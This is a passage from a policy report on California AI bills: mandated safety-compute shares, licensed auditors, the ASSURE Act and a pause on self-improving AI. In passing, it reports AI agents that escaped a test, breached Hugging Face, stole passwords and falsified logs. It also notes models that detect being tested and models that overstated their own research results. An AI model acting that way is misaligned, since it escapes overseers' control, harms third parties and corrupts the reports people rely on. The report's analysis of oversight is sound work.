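Even a careful system leaves a margin of error that is large next to the quantity it measures. In the longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method isn't robust enough when companies have strong reasons to cheat. With stronger auditing, they think, the error could come down to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, it exceeds Anthropic's entire safety share. An error of that size is tolerable in a rule that limits capabilities research to, say,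 20 percent of compute. For a rule that requires 5 percent for safety, it could hide the whole amount. (The question of who would do the checking belongs with California's audit law.)

### Health insurers and the 80 percent rule

Governments have required minimum spending ratios in other industries, and economists have studied how companies responded. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, set a minimum "medical loss ratio", the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical claims and on improving care. Since 2011 the minimum has been 80 percent for plans sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for those sold to large employers. An insurer that falls short has to refund the difference. Legislators hoped that insurers would cut overhead and profit, and that premiums would fall.

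But an insurer can raise the share of premiums it spends on claims either by cutting premiums or by letting claims rise. If it collects $100 in premiums and pays $70 in claims, it can reach 80 percent by cutting premiums to $87.50, which leaves $17.50 for overhead and profit. It keeps more, $20, if it holds premiums at $100 and lets claims rise to $80.

Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, used the rule's introduction as a natural experiment. They compared insurers by how far below the minimum they had been beforehand, since those already above it had no reason to change. Claims rose almost one-for-one with an insurer's shortfall. They rose 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market, and premiums did not change.

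This was a disappointment for health policy, but it is encouraging for an AI safety share, where the aim is to increase safety spending. The insurers did spend more on what the law named, rather than merely relabeling their overhead. However, higher claims can mean more care, higher prices, or an insurer that has stopped questioning bills. A lab below its minimum could likewise pay more for the same safety research, by renting more expensive chips or raising salaries.

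The comparison with health insurers is weakest on measurement. Insurers pay medical claims to outside hospitals and doctors, and an auditor can check the invoices. Safety research happens inside the lab, and the lab decides what counts as safety research. Insurers had less room to relabel spending than Halden would, so their behavior probably shows how a ratio rule works under better conditions than AI would offer.

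### India's 2 percent rule

From April 2014, India's Companies Act of 2013 required large companies to spend at least 2 percent of their profits, averaged over the three previous years, on corporate social responsibility, such as schools, sanitation or hunger relief. The rule applied to any company with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, sales of at least 10 billion or a net profit of at least 50 million. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why.

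*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) compared companies above and below these thresholds, before and after the law. Anything that affected all Indian businesses, such as a recession, should show up in both groups and cancel out. The paper found that the law raised spending on social causes among the companies it covered. Those that had been giving less than 2 percent gave more, but large companies that had been giving more than 2 percent cut back.

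One explanation is that the minimum also worked as a target. Before the law, a company that gave 4 percent could call itself unusually generous, but once 2 percent became the standard for a responsible company, the rest was easier to cut. The comparison of spending can't confirm that this was the motive.

This finding matters for anyone setting a minimum share for AI safety. If a law set the minimum at 5 percent of research compute, Anthropic would already comply on its own figures, and its finance staff could argue for cutting the extra percentage point. Developers below the minimum would have to raise their share, but those above it might lower theirs, so safety research would grow overall only if the increases were larger than the cuts. A legislature could limit the cuts by setting the minimum well above current practice or by forbidding a company to lower its share from the previous year.

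India's rules usefully excluded spending in the normal course of a company's business. A similar exclusion would stop Halden from counting training for helpfulness as safety spending, without a long argument about whether that training makes models safer.

Unlike most charity, some safety research helps a company make its product, so an AI lab has more reasons than an Indian cement maker to exceed the minimum. A company that loses money, as several AI developers have for years, would owe nothing under a rule set at two percent of profit, which is a reason to base the share on research spending or compute instead.

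### Who gives up the chips

A minimum share for safety leaves the lab to decide which other uses of compute to cut. The lab could take chips from capabilities research, which slows the next model, or from customers, who then get slower answers or tighter limits. Gan models this choice mathematically.

In the model, a lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent in serving customers. Over 18 months, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. Without a change of course, the chance of losing control of it is 75 percent. That figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model's results are useful mainly for comparing policies.

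If customers give up enough chips to raise the safety share to a constant 14.8 percent, the chance of disaster falls to about 58 percent. This triples the safety compute, but the lab learns only about 36 percent faster, because Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated chips and that the other half grows with the square root of its compute.

A share that changes over time works better than a fixed one. The lab can put 25.8 percent into safety until AI has covered the first three-tenths of the way, then go back to 5 percent. Customers lose the same amount of service overall, but the risk falls to 52 percent. Safety knowledge gained early protects the lab from then on, and customers give up less because compute is still scarce at that stage. If this is right, a single fixed percentage is a poor choice for a statute, and a high share now is worth more than the same share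 later. The result depends on safety knowledge staying useful as models get stronger, which many researchers doubt.

Gan also asks whether taking the extra safety compute from customers or from capabilities research would harm society less. If the sacrifice by customers is small, the answer depends mainly on whether they can use the lab's research chips as soon as capabilities research no longer needs them, at the end of the 18 months. If they can, delaying that moment harms them a lot, so the extra compute should come from customers. If they can't, the delay does little harm, and capabilities research should give up chips too. Other assumptions can reverse the answer. For example, if capabilities research already takes more than about 64 percent of compute, losing chips delays it so little that the chips should come from there in either case. Anthropic appears to be above that threshold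 based on its accounts for 2026, although the 73 percent includes free users.

A lab left to itself might do the opposite. Gan reads Anthropic's filing as a sign that the company sells less computing than its customers would buy because it values research above the extra revenue. If such a company had to find chips for safety, it would probably ration customers further rather than cut its capabilities research. The safety team would then grow without delaying the next model.

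### Why a promise may need a law

A company pays the full cost of its safety work, but the benefits are shared by everyone who would suffer if a model got out of control. Companies therefore tend to spend too little on safety, for the same reason that factories without pollution laws make too much smoke. Competition makes this worse, which is also the argument for a joint pacing agreement. Bengio and Hinton's group expected companies without binding rules to cut corners on safety.

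Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing for Anthropic's share sale to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to get AI to build better AI. This is a commentator's summary, and companies list every possible danger in such filings. But a company that tells investors this will find it hard to spend a third of its research budget on safety if its competitors don't.

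Superalignment's history shows that the pledge failed inside the company, a problem the pollution analogy leaves out. A safety team has to ask for chips every quarter alongside teams that can point to a product and a launch date. It may get them while a founder supports it and lose them when the founder leaves. Under a legal minimum, the safety team's chips would no longer be up for discussion, and Leike could have cited a law instead of a blog post.

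A mandate could do this without setting the ideal percentage, as long as the required share is large enough to matter and defined tightly enough that companies can't fill it with helpfulness training.

### Regulating results instead

The usual objection to a spending rule is that a government should focus on how safe a model is and leave the budget to the company. If one lab makes a model safe with 3 percent of its compute and another fails with 30 percent, a spending rule penalizes the lab that succeeded. Aviation regulators require evidence that an aircraft can fly safely, regardless of what share of its budget the maker spent on safety.

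Bengio and Hinton's group want this as well as the one-third share. They propose that developers make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system will stay within limits the government has set. It would list the possible hazards, describe the precautions against each, and make claims that a test could prove false. The developer would carry the burden of proof. One attraction is that a safety case takes little work for a weak model, which can easily be shown to be incapable of much harm, and takes more work as models improve. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can therefore agree on the rule.

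The Hugging Face breach supports this approach. OpenAI could have listed its hacking tests as safety work in a spending report, but in a safety case for running them, it would have had to explain what kept the agents off the internet.

But regulating results requires a way to measure them, and nobody has a good one for frontier models. An engineer can measure a wing's strength by loading it until it breaks. A test can show that a model is dangerous, but the same researchers say it can't reliably show that a model is safe, because the model may behave differently in a slightly different setting. The model may also detect that it is being tested. Anyone who judges a safety case has to rely on methods that safety research is supposed to supply, and those methods aren't ready.

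A rule about results also gives a company little reason to work on problems that its current models don't have. If this year's model passes, the lab has complied and can postpone research on how to supervise a model three generations later, which is the kind of work OpenAI's Superalignment team did. Companies can get around a required share in many ways, but it at least pays for such work before there is a test that could make it necessary for compliance.

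## California's audit law and the plan to place auditors inside AI companies

Becker wants independent evaluators to verify what AI companies report about their compute. California already has two laws on such evaluators, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. They set rules for who can become a verifier and how auditors must behave, but they don't require frontier developers to hire either. The ASSURE Act, which lawmakers introduced on the same day as Becker's bill, would place auditors inside the companies.

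The experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had already argued for outside checks. In a passage that ARI quotes, they wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can mislead the public even when the evidence is available, as tobacco companies did.

### Where the idea of a licensed verifier came from

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, has long argued that governments should license private companies to do much of the work of regulating AI. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, her 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, describes how this could work. A government might limit how often a chatbot may give usable help with a nerve agent. Several licensed firms would each devise tests to measure this, and every developer would have to hire one of them. The government would revoke the license of a firm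 whose clients kept exceeding the limit.

Private firms can pay engineers more than an agency can and can change their tests faster, but developers would look for the most lenient firm. Revoking verifiers' licenses deters leniency when failures are common enough to count, but it works poorly for catastrophes. If a careless verifier's clients together ran a 1 percent risk of disaster each year, the verifier would still have a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years.

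Hadfield and the nonprofit Fathom now call such a firm an independent verification organization (IVO). In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield compares an IVO's work to a crash test of the product, with the government deciding how much risk is acceptable. She distinguishes this from an audit of whether a lab kept its promises.

Fathom was also the source of SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Jerry McNerney, who has since introduced the bill for a temporary pause, wrote SB 813. His first version, summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers and given developers civil immunity for harm caused by their certified models. By January 2026 McNerney had proposed a state commission on AI standards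 instead. A later version, described by the California State Assembly, also provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final law, which the Senate accepted 37 to 0, does not include the immunity, the commission or the advanced standard.

### What the two laws create

SB 813 makes the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for designating IVOs. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish its criteria and application requirements by January 1, 2028, after consulting working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants must show their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use.

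AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, adds a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody can sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registration is much easier than designation and is little evidence of an auditor's skill, because an auditor mainly has to pay a fee and submit information about itself, including its operating procedure and any accreditations (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

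Suppose Halden, the made-up developer from earlier sections, hires an IVO in 2029 to audit its safety controls. Halden chooses the firm and pays it. SB 813 allows reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the findings. The firm can't depend on Halden operationally, and AB 1405 bars it from auditing systems it designed. It also can't assign anyone who held a relevant job at Halden in the previous 12 months.

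Neither law gives the auditor a right to see anything in particular, so its access depends on the contract. If Halden refuses to show its security logs, the auditor must describe the gap in its report. The report must also state what the auditor found, how Halden might fix each deficiency, and whether Halden followed its own safety rules, as far as the audit covered them. In Hadfield's terms, this is closer to an audit than to a crash test, although the state is supposed to choose IVOs for their ability to assess risk.

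The auditor gives the report to Halden. The two laws don't require Halden to publish it, send it to the state or fix anything. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand the unredacted audit report, according to LegiPlex's bill summary. If one of Halden's models later hurts someone and the victim sues, SB 813 makes the fact that an audit took place relevant but not conclusive. The clause refers to performing an audit to a recognized standard and doesn't mention passing it.

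An auditor that does bad work has more to lose. The agency can suspend or end an IVO's designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or weak cybersecurity. It can also remove an auditor from the registry, after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. But investigations under AB 1405 depend on reports of misconduct, and the people best placed to report it work for the auditor or the audited company. The law protects the auditor's employees from retaliation for reporting it.

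SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes its framework as voluntary, but other laws can still require audits. SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day after SB 813, requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Illinois went further in July with the first state law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026).

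OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both California laws. Supporting the California laws committed them to little, because they can decline to take part, whereas the Illinois law imposes a duty on them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the California laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the group's concern that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this concern by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to let companies reuse similar audits.

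Becker's bill would create some mandatory work for California's verifiers, but the state might not designate them in time. If his bill took effect on January 1, 2028, companies would have to submit their first monthly reports within weeks. The agency's criteria for IVOs aren't due until that day, and applications come afterward. Unless the agency moved early, Cal OES would have to start with evaluators that the state had not designated.

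It is also unclear whether checking a compute report would count as a covered AI audit. Reviewing the system that tracks Halden's chip use probably would, since Halden would need that system to comply with Becker's law, but simply counting the hours again might not. AB 1405 also exempts any audit that another statute requires before AB 1405's "effective dates". If that means the 2029 dates, evaluators working under a 2028 Becker law might never have to register or follow the independence rules. Becker could avoid both problems by requiring registered auditors in his bill.

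### The ASSURE Act

The ASSURE Act would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt a company's model training in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). That article summarizes a Wall Street Journal story and attributes the bill to "California lawmakers" without naming an author. The bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

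The extension to development could matter a great deal because it could cover the months of training and testing before release, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. Wider coverage might also include a well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model but earns too little for most of SB 53's duties to apply.

An auditor who works inside a company sees things that a yearly visitor misses. The closest American precedent is probably in nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every commercial reactor site. They can walk into the control room, and the commission normally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Those inspectors are federal employees, while the ASSURE Act's auditors would come from third parties, so the auditors' independence would depend on who hires them and who can dismiss them.

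Such an auditor might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. An auditor who could see OpenAI's security alerts might have questioned the one on June 27, but OpenAI's staff misjudged that alert, and an outsider could have too. The emergency power might not have helped either, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a power to stop training might not cover tests.

The ASSURE Act and Becker's bill complement each other fairly well. The monthly reports under Becker's bill would need nearly continuous checking, and an auditor already working inside the company with access to its systems could do that more cheaply than a new team each month. The ASSURE Act's emergency halt would also add a power that Newsom recommended and Becker's bill apparently lacks. If both bills passed separately, though, a company might have two sets of outsiders examining the same logs for different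 agencies.

### Checking one percentage

Suppose Halden reports that it used 8 million chip-hours for research in March and that 400,000 of them, or 5 percent, went to safety. To check this, an evaluator has to establish how much compute Halden had, which jobs used it, and what those jobs were for.

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, lease and cloud invoices | How many chips Halden controls | Chips held by an affiliate or partner |
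| Log of the software that assigns jobs to chips | Who ran each job, on which chips and for how long | The job's purpose |
| Power and utilization data | Whether the chips were busy | What they were computing |
| Code, data and saved models from a job | What the job did | Who used the result later |
| Project plans and staff interviews | Why someone ran the job | Plans written to satisfy the evaluator |

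The invoices show that Halden has 12,000 chips for research. March has 744 hours, so those chips could have supplied about 8.9 million chip-hours. Halden reported 8 million, which leaves roughly 10 percent for idle time and repairs. If the power data show the chips running at full load all month, some jobs are missing from the report.

Hidden chips are a bigger problem. If a Halden affiliate rented another 6,000 chips abroad and ran them all month on capabilities research, the true total would be nearly 12.5 million chip-hours, and the safety share would be 3.2 percent. The evaluator couldn't detect this from the logs of Halden's main cluster. They would need the financial accounts of Halden and its affiliates, where a rental bill that large is hard to hide.

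The evaluator can check the labels without reading every job. She can pick 300 of the 400,000 safety hours at random and examine the job behind each one. A job that ran ten times as long is then ten times as likely to come up. Suppose 60 of the 300 hours belong to work that isn't safety research. Then about 20 percent of the reported safety hours are wrong, and the real share is about 4 percent. With 95 percent confidence, the share lies between about 3.8 and 4.2 percent.

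The evaluator's judgment matters more than the size of the sample. A strict evaluator who rejected a third of the sampled hours would report 3.3 percent, while a lenient one who rejected a tenth would report 4.5 percent. A tighter definition of safety research would narrow that gap, but a larger sample would not. The evaluator also has to track how a job's output is used after the job ends. Halden might train a model to spot errors in other models' code, label it as a safety monitor, and then in April use it as a grader in training its next product to program.

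A company could also cheat by altering its logs. One defense is to give each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so that changing one entry changes every later hash. If Halden sent Cal OES the latest hash every night, it could not rewrite March's logs in April without detection, and the hashes would reveal nothing about its research. This method detects only changes made after an entry is written, so it would not catch an engineer who labeled a job falsely at the start.

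The company's own models might also falsify records, as OpenAI's agents did during the summer. An evaluator should therefore want copies of the logs on a separate system that neither Halden's engineers nor its agents can change.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The company would later give its training data, code and intermediate copies of the model to an inspector, who would rerun short stretches of the training to see whether they produced the stored fingerprints. A match is good evidence that the chips did the training the company described. Shavit designed the method to detect large forbidden training runs, so it can establish what Halden trained but not whether the work counts as safety research. It also works less well for the many small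 experiments that make up much of such research.

All of this would expose valuable secrets. A rival who learned that a job used 8,000 chips for a month could work out roughly how large Halden's next model will be, and could see from the code which methods worked and which Halden abandoned. An evaluator that serves all five labs would hold all their secrets, making it an attractive target for thieves. Evaluators could reduce the risk by working on Halden's premises and taking out only their totals and notes.

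Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold information. Without a legal right of access, an evaluator can do little about redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's report. AB 1405 at least requires auditors to describe material gaps in what they could see. Becker's bill could require companies to publish that description next to the percentage, so that readers would know when an evaluator had confirmed the total but not the labels.

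### Whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them

Economists have tested this directly with environmental auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As under SB 813, the company chose and paid the auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomized trial with 473 plants. They left 240 under the usual system. For the other 233, they changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

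- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool
- a second team remeasured a random sample of the auditors' readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports

The researchers also sent their own teams to measure pollution at plants in both groups. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. The plants they audited then cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters.

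This is strong evidence because the plants that got the new rules were chosen at random. It also suggests that SB 813's ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result is too weak. Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to write clean reports even without a bonus, since a plant that disliked an honest report could hire someone else the next year. Halden could do the same. The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the same plants got all of them.

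AI auditors may do better than the Gujarati ones because Hadfield's few established evaluators depend on their reputations, and journalists follow their work closely. But an AI auditor's work is harder to check. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and expect a similar number, whereas two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a job was safety research. Cal OES could still have a second evaluator classify some of the same jobs without seeing the first one's answers. It would be suspicious if the two sets of answers differed widely and the first always favored the company.

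Random assignment would be harder to copy with five labs and a handful of evaluators, although Cal OES could rotate the evaluators. Central payment would be easy, because Becker's bill could charge the labs a fee and have the state pay the evaluators from it. If it took an hour to review the job from each sampled hour, 300 reviews a month would occupy two people at each lab, or ten across the five labs. At $500,000 a person, they would cost $5 million a year, which would be trivial for the labs even if the accounting work tripled the total.

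Future jobs create a conflict of interest too. AB 1405 forbids people to seek or accept work with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterward, but Bauer-Kahan dropped that rule. An evaluator could now ask Halden for a job as soon as its audit ends. The temptation is real because the same few people move among all the institutions involved. According to the author notes in the report by Ziosi and colleagues, one contributor had since moved to Cal OES, another had moved to Anthropic, and an adviser had moved to OpenAI.

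### The shortage of evaluators

California may not have enough qualified people to audit AI companies. Hadfield writes that the best independent testing comes from "a few small outfits", such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which rely on whatever access they can negotiate. She concedes that adequate tests for the most powerful models don't exist yet. Independence rules further reduce the number of eligible auditors. For example, if METR helped Anthropic design its system for counting compute, AB 1405 would bar METR from auditing that system.

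The California Chamber of Commerce used this problem to argue against AB 1405. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, its witness called the bill "premature," saying that nobody has objective standards for judging an AI auditor and that a registry would therefore lend credibility to bad ones. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that businesses could not function without audited financial statements. The comparison partly supports the Chamber. Financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules, and since the Enron scandal a federal oversight board has inspected samples of their work. California's AI auditors have no comparable rulebook, and AB 1405 doesn't require routine inspections.

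Hadfield attributes the shortage to weak demand. Companies spend tens of billions of dollars building AI and very little overseeing it, so few people make a career of testing it. A steady market for verification would attract investors and staff, who would develop the missing tests. This is plausible, but a market grows fastest when customers are required to buy, and California's framework is voluntary. Hadfield herself thinks verification of catastrophic risks should be mandatory, as it would be under the federal FRONTIER Act, which provides for licensed verifiers.

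Another possible answer is delay, as in the audit rule dropped from SB 53. AB 1405 leaves more than two years before registration begins. But models may change more in that time than the auditing profession does.

The shortage is less severe for Becker's bill than it looks, because much of the work doesn't require an expert in AI safety. Accountants can trace chip purchases and rentals, and engineers who run large data centers can compare job logs with power data. AB 1405 already lets licensed accountants meet its independence rules by following those of their own profession. Only checking the labels requires people who understand the research, and they can check a sample to limit the work. The ASSURE Act would require far more of these experts, because an auditor working inside a lab to judge whether its tests are safe has to understand nearly everything the lab does.

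## McNerney's moratorium and the attempt to limit self-improving AI

State Senator Jerry McNerney wants to pause recursive self-improvement, while Becker's bill would only cap it. AI already does much of the work of building AI, so both senators face the difficulty of defining which part of that work to restrict.

### McNerney's bills

McNerney worked in clean energy as an engineer and consultant for more than 20 years before entering politics, according to his office's *Press Releases*. He then served 16 years in Congress and won his state Senate seat in 2024. On December 7, 2026, he introduced a bill to temporarily pause the development of self-improving AI. Another of his measures would put AI development under constant human supervision by outside evaluators, according to Focal News. An earlier bill created these evaluators, almost certainly SB 813, his law on independent verification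 organizations.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists four aims for a package introduced the same day: a moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards, and emergency shutdown plans. The first two match McNerney's measures, so the standards and shutdown plans are probably his as well. The oversight measure looks very similar to the ASSURE Act, which would put auditors inside AI companies, so they may be the same bill.

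Early coverage does not give the length of the pause, its definition of self-improvement or the conditions for ending it. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report on a planned federal bill from Representative Ro Khanna, which would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Such a ban would last until the problem is addressed, but someone would have to decide when the safeguards are good enough. Since nobody can yet show reliably that a frontier model is safe, a strict official might never lift the ban.

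A fixed end date avoids that problem, but a company could spend a 12-month pause buying chips and planning automated research, then start the research the day after the pause ended. McNerney could combine the two approaches by setting an end date and letting the Legislature extend the pause once if developers had not met stated conditions.

The start date may matter even more. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, collects the companies' own timetables. OpenAI's Sam Altman aims for a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought his company might be one to two years from having models that build the next generation on their own. If they are right,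 the pause would begin at about the time the self-improving AI it is supposed to prevent arrives. McNerney could write the bill as an urgency measure, which takes effect on signature, but that needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

The oversight measure also depends on SB 813's timetable. The state has until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for evaluators, and continuous oversight of several companies would need far more evaluators than exist now.

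The California governor's office has recommended that the state have an emergency power and that companies have verified procedures for shutting down their models. A shutdown plan would be useful only if it covered more than switching off a model on the company's own servers. In July, OpenAI's agents were also running code on Hugging Face's servers, had taken over a customer's application on Modal, and held stolen passwords. A plan for that case would have to list which credentials to cancel and whom to call at other companies. It would still not have helped before July 19, because OpenAI did not know the agents were its own.

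### Why a pause needs a sharper definition than a cap

McNerney's pause is a cap of zero, so the definition of self-improvement matters much more than it does under Becker's cap. If an inspector wrongly classified 1 percent of a lab's compute as self-improvement, a lab that keeps 2 percentage points below Becker's limit would still comply, but the same mistake would put a lab in breach of McNerney's pause.

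Newsom's recommendations define self-improvement narrowly, as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". No company is known to do this, so a pause on it would stop nothing today, and a company could avoid the pause by having an engineer approve each step. Fist and colleagues use a much broader term, "automated AI R&D", for any use of AI to speed up AI research. A pause on that would forbid most of the programming at Anthropic, where Claude writes the great majority of the code, so McNerney needs a definition between the two.

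One weakness of the cap is that it grows with a company's compute unless Cal OES keeps lowering it. Under a pause, an inspector who finds one forbidden project also does not have to measure its size. But Cal OES could adjust a cap every quarter as it learned more, while the Legislature would have to settle most of the terms of a pause in advance.

The two bills could work in sequence. A short pause would give Cal OES time to hire staff and test a definition, and a cap could then replace the pause. The senators would have to write one definition for both bills for this to work.

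### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

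AI can write most of the code for a research project without speeding up the project much, largely because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes 20 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it five times faster, the project still takes 84 days. The team has to decide what to try, wait for chips and interpret results, and AI would have to speed up those stages too for the project to go twice as fast.

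Weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. He meant AI helping to build its successors, which is much looser than Good's closed loop, and progress may also have changed since the October measurements. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it rests on an index and a count of code changes, while Kavukcuoglu was giving his own judgment and has products to promote.

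Evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR, whose estimate of a doubling was discussed earlier, had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, where they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On the main measure, a score that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's score had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

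That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said the figure may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But its figure of 80 percent for AI's part in the speed-up is a guess, and it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI improves fastest.

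Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Its stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

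Anthropic's own statements show how much a small difference in the estimated speedup can matter. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but concluded that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

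OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, describes coding agents as speeding up some research tasks a great deal and others little. It tracks inputs (agent use compared with labor costs, and how researchers spend their time) and outputs (code changed, experiments run, and scores on an ability index). Regulators would need both, because a lab can double its use of agents without making better models.

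In controlled tests, AI is strong at research engineering, which means writing and running the code for an experiment. Fist and colleagues cite a task in which models had to speed up the training of another model, and Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people given the same amount of time. The evidence is more mixed on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses and improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

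Epoch AI found much less ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on October 7. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results, which matters for any lab that lets a model decide what to try next based on its own reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores show little about their ability to invent one.

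The tests may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. For now, there is strong evidence that AI saves AI researchers work, moderate evidence that it has sped up progress at Anthropic, and weak evidence that it has done so across the industry. Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August, according to Fist and colleagues.

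This creates a problem for Becker's bill if Cal OES can act only after finding that AI is advancing dangerously fast. A finding based on Anthropic's numbers might lead to limits on Google, whose own numbers are not unusual. An official who chose a doubling as the trigger would have had to decide in October whether 1.4, 1.9 or 1.97 was the right figure.

### What would count as self-improvement

Observers disagree about whether self-improvement has begun, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Some see today's AI-assisted research as the early stage of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools in a process that people direct. A statute can avoid this question by listing activities, of which four matter most, and counting the compute each one uses.

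An engineer at Halden, the made-up developer from earlier sections, asks the company's current model to rewrite the software that trains the next one. Writing the code takes very little compute, but the training run that uses it may take millions of chip-hours. A cap should count only the compute used to write the code. If it also counted the run, almost every training run at every lab would count as self-improvement, including those that people planned from start to finish.

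Halden's model generates training data by writing a million programming problems with worked solutions, and the next model learns from them. This passes ability directly to the successor, so a cap should count the compute used, which is easy to find in the job logs. Text that Halden's model first wrote for paying customers is harder to count. Halden would have recorded that compute as customer service. If its customers' contracts allow it, Halden could later train on the same text and have no new compute to report for generating it.

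In reinforcement learning, the new model attempts a task many times and an older model scores the attempts. A cap should count the compute the older model uses, since it is helping to train its successor. Counting the new model's attempts as well would restrict a standard training method. Developers also use grading to train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a strict cap would make that training more expensive unless the law exempted it.

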